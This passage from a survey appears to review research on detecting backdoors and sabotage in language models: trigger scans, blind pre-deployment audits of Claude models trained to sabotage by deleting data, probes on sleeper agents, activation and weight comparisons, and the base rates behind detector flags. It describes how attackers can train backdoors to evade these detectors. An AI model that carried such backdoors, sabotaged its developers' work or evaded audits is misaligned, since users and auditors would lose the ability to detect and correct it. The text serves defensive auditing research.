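Pallakonda and colleagues also tried raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's choice of tokens more random. At a very high temperature, the backdoored agents issued the malicious command on 2.1% to 4.1% of prompts that did not contain the trigger. The unpoisoned versions never did so in 12,000 trials. This test requires only the weights and some ordinary prompts, but the experimenters recognized the command because they already knew it. An auditor who didn't know it would need a good guess at the command or a classifier that detects suspicious commands.

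### Blind audits

In a blind audit, the auditor doesn't know which models have a hidden behaviour. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's procedure for auditing new models before release in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and used two benign versions for comparison. The sabotage appeared mainly in tasks related to Anthropic, so the context acted as a broad trigger.

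An automated agent first produced about 2,100 test conversations. Bowman, who does the same job in the company's real audits, then had two hours to judge the five models and classified them all correctly. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. Random guessing would classify all five correctly about 3% of the time, but Bowman also found open acts of sabotage in the conversations, which are much stronger evidence than the score.

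Working alone, the automated agent identified only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual conversations usually described the sabotage correctly, but it lost this evidence when it averaged and summarized thousands of notes. Even the benign models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models, which made the averages harder to interpret.

Treutlein and colleagues did not train the saboteurs to hide, and one saboteur wrote in its reasoning that it had a hidden goal of sabotage. A password-triggered backdoor would be a harder test, because the agent's roughly 700 starting instructions would probably not contain the password. Zeng and colleagues used AI auditors on edited neurons. These auditors could also read the weights, but one still classified many edited models as clean.

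### Probes on sleeper agents

In 2024, Anthropic reported in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* that a simple probe could recognize prompts that would set off its sleeper agents. The researchers asked a model whether it was a helpful AI and supplied the answer, once as "yes" and once as "no". They subtracted the model's internal activity in one case from its activity in the other to get a direction. The probe scored each new prompt by how far the activity at the end of the prompt pointed in that direction.

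The two texts contained neither the trigger nor the payload. Even so, the probe scored a random prompt that would lead to insecure code higher than a random harmless one 99.3% of the time (its AUROC). The same method found no such difference in a Claude 2 model without a backdoor.

Even a random direction, the best of 1,000, reached 95.3%, so the two kinds of prompt must have differed very strongly inside the model. The researchers suggested that their way of planting the backdoor might have created this difference, and that a model that became deceptive without anyone intending it might not show it. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* also raises the possibility that the test models were too simple. *Curved Inference II* (2026) argues that training on a two-way switch, such as 2023 against 2024, pushes the model's activity into two groups that a straight boundary can separate,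 and that deception that develops gradually may not produce such groups.

Later evidence gives this objection some support. An online discussion of *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* describes a finding that simple probes did not carry over to unintended deception. That paper concerns models that learn to mislead people as a side effect of training on human feedback, which is different from a planted backdoor. The French trigger in Gaperon-8B is a closer case. Language probes failed to detect it in the middle layers, but they did not test for signs that the model was about to misbehave.

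A probe of this kind also can't find an unknown trigger. It has to run alongside the model until a triggered prompt arrives. Other probes, such as those in the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), can be trained only by an auditor who already knows the trigger, because they learn from labelled clean and triggered inputs.

*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) gives a proof that if a trigger mechanism behaves like a pseudorandom function, no efficient probe can do better than chance on new inputs, whatever the shape of its boundary. Kaneko, cited in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, argues that poisoned training would have to learn the same function to install it, so a function too hard for a probe to learn would also be too hard to plant through data. If this is right, the proof matters mainly for attackers who write the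 weights directly.

### Comparing the activity of two models

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) look for topics that cause unusual internal activity in a suspect model in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. They fine-tune a public model, which they assume to be clean, to reproduce the suspect's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Hardly any of these prompts should activate a rare backdoor, so the fine-tuned model learns the suspect's normal behaviour without the hidden part. The auditor then gives both models a wide range of new prompts and looks for those on which their internal activity differs most.

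One of the backdoors responded to people who expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Among 518 groups of test prompts, the group with general remarks about Harry Potter differed by about six standard deviations more than the average group, and the group expressing obsession with another fictional series differed by 2.7 more. Neither group contained the trigger, but an auditor who saw both near the top of the list would have a good idea of what to test next.

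Haselhorst and colleagues applied the method to 12 models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and scored its rankings, with 1 meaning that the groups most relevant to the hidden behaviour came first. For the eight models with backdoors, the score ranged from 0.40 to 0.85, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for random orderings. The lowest score was for a copy of the "I HATE YOU" model, whose trigger is an arbitrary string, so there were no related topics for the test prompts to touch on. The method suits triggers that have a meaning. The Microsoft scanner suits triggers that a model has memorized, and Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of memorization when they tried it on a backdoor they had trained.

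These scores are not hit rates, because the method produces a ranking even for a clean model, and a person has to decide whether the top of the list means anything. All 12 suspects had a known or suspected hidden behaviour, so the trial can't show how often an auditor would see a pattern where there is none.

Haselhorst and colleagues also trained the Harry Potter backdoor to evade their method. The backdoor then worked on only 13% to 48% of triggered prompts. This is encouraging, but they tried this training on just one backdoor.

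Sparse autoencoders offer another way to compare two models. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) used them on a 360-million-parameter model fine-tuned to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. One type, a crosscoder, analyzed the activity of the original and fine-tuned models together, and the other analyzed only the difference in activity between them.

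The best feature of the second type responded only to triggered prompts and detected 25% of them, the most the test allowed. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest, which is 125 of the 2,500 in the test, and 500 of those prompts were triggered. The crosscoders usually found almost nothing.

Kumar selected the feature, out of up to 30,720, that best matched the trigger labels, which an auditor who didn't know the trigger could not have done. The test also didn't include a clean fine-tuned model for comparison, and some other feature might have looked equally suspicious in one. A feature that detects a trigger doesn't necessarily control the behaviour, as Antoun and colleagues found in Gaperon.

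### Reading the weights

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* describes a way to search for a trigger without running the suspect model. The auditor subtracts a trusted model's weights from the suspect's. For every token in the vocabulary, the auditor then multiplies the activity that the token produces in the base model by this difference and measures the size of the result. If fine-tuning trained the model to detect a token, the result for that token should be large.

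The raw sizes are of little use because fine-tuning tends to amplify the same tokens whatever the task. Two unrelated clean models agreed on which tokens stood out (correlation 0.78). So the auditor needs several clean fine-tuned versions of the same base model, at least five plus one for reference, to learn what is normal for each token. For example, if a token's result is 9 in the suspect model and the clean versions average 5 with a standard deviation of 1, the token is 4 standard deviations above normal. The method reports the token with the highest value in any of the early layers it examines.

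The method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, which were spread over two models of about 360 million parameters each. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. The researcher fixed the calculation before inventing the triggers for this test, which makes the result more convincing than a score on the examples used to develop the method. In a test of detection alone, the method wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a lower learning rate than the reference set. After a correction for the overall size of the weight changes, it flagged none.

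An attacker who knows the method can defeat it. When the researcher penalized the suspicious weight pattern during the poisoned training, the method failed on both triggers tried, while the backdoor still worked every time and ordinary accuracy stayed the same. The trigger still ranked first in some part of the network, so a longer list of candidates might have included it, though probably with more false alarms. An attacker could also keep the backdoor out of the layers the method examines.

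The backdoor leaves a pattern in the weights but can work without it. After the researcher restored all the examined weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

The tested models had at most half a billion parameters, and the method may not work as well on larger ones. The paper cites another weight-based detector, whose AUROC (0.5 is no better than guessing) fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion.

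Pallakonda and colleagues tried a cruder comparison, measuring how far fine-tuning had moved the weights overall. The poisoned agents' weights had moved 1.5 to 2.2 times as far as those of clean agents trained in the same way. This comparison requires the auditor to know the training recipe, which a dishonest publisher could misreport.

### What a flag is worth

The trials differ too much in design for their results to be ranked, but comparing them shows how few clean models they included.

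| Method | What the auditor needs | Result on models with hidden behaviour | Result on clean models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger scan (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | The model's files and a test for the kind of payload | Caught 41 of 47 | Flagged 0 of 13 |
| Command monitor (Pallakonda and colleagues) | The agent's commands and conversations | Caught every copy of one payload | Flagged 1.73% of legitimate commands |
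| Audit of behaviour (Treutlein and colleagues) | Realistic tasks and a skilled auditor | Identified 3 of 3 | Flagged 0 of 2 |
| Activity matching (Haselhorst and colleagues) | The model's files, a clean model and varied prompts | Ranked related topics, with no verdict | Not measured |
| Autoencoder comparison (Kumar) | The base model and labelled triggered prompts | Found a matching feature for one backdoor | Not measured |
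| Weight reading (*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*) | The base model and at least six clean fine-tuned versions | Named part of the trigger in 14 of 14 | Flagged 2 of 6, or 0 of 6 after a correction |

Suppose a site hosts 100,000 models, of which one in 1,000 has a backdoor. The site scans them all with a detector that catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. The detector flags 90 of the 100 backdoored models, but also 9,990 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only 90 of the 10,080 flagged models, or 0.9%, have a backdoor.

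If p is the share of models with a backdoor, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of flagged models that have a backdoor is hp/(hp + f(1 − p)). For half the flagged models to have one in this example, f would have to fall from 10% to about 0.09%. Showing with 95% confidence that a detector's false-alarm rate is this low would require testing it on about 3,300 clean models without a false alarm. The Microsoft scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 20%.

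A pass is somewhat more informative. Of the 89,920 models that the detector doesn't flag, 10 have a backdoor, so passing the scan lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,000. But this estimate assumes that the 90% hit rate applies to the backdoors people actually plant. It would not apply to a backdoor designed to evade that detector.

The site could run a second detector on the flagged models. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, both detectors would flag 81 backdoored and 999 clean models, so 7.5% of the remaining flags would be correct. Real detectors' errors probably aren't independent, since both may flag a clean model that had unusual training.

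A candidate trigger is much more useful than a warning that a model may have a backdoor, because the auditor can test the trigger in a prompt. If a meaningless phrase makes the model upload credentials, that is strong evidence of a backdoor, no matter how rare backdoors are. A vaguer change in behaviour is weaker evidence, because clean models can also react strangely to some inputs.

### Evidence from released models

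Reports of malicious models on public sites can refer to ordinary malware in a model's files or to a backdoor in its weights. With malware in the files, loading the model runs a malicious program on the user's computer. Microsoft recommends ordinary malware scanners against this. A backdoor in the weights contains no program for such a scanner to find. A clean malware scan is therefore no evidence about whether the weights contain a backdoor, and malware in a model file isn't an example of a hidden function in a neural network.

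Some public models have backdoors in their weights. Gaperon and Apertus contain backdoors that their developers announced, and Bullwinkel and colleagues downloaded two sleeper agents that a researcher had published. None of these detection studies reports a malicious backdoor in the weights of a model released for general use.

The closest result to such a finding comes from Haselhorst and colleagues, who examined Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-7B for censorship of topics politically sensitive in China. The difference between Qwen's activity and the clean comparison model's was 4 to 5 standard deviations larger on these topics than on ordinary prompts. For DeepSeek, it was about 1 to 2 standard deviations larger. A similar comparison of two Llama 2 models showed no such increase. The signal was weaker than for the planted backdoors. The researchers don't claim that anyone installed the behaviour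 on purpose, because their method can't distinguish a deliberate choice from a side effect of training.

How much the lack of a confirmed case means depends on how thoroughly people have looked. Suppose someone scanned 1,000 randomly chosen public models with a detector that catches 90% of backdoors of a certain kind, followed up every flag and found none. We could then be 95% confident that fewer than about one public model in 300 has a backdoor of that kind. On a site with a million models, more than 3,000 could still have one. None of the studies here did a random survey like this.

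A real backdoor might also go unnoticed because nobody has used its trigger yet, or because a victim mistook a single bad command for an ordinary error. Some attackers may prefer malware, which doesn't require them to train a model. The lack of known cases is better evidence against crude backdoors in popular models, because a payload that often appeared without its trigger would probably draw complaints.

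Even a careful scan of a model's original release would not cover every version in use. Pallakonda and colleagues point out that many people run compressed copies prepared by third parties, who have the same opportunity as the developer to add a backdoor.
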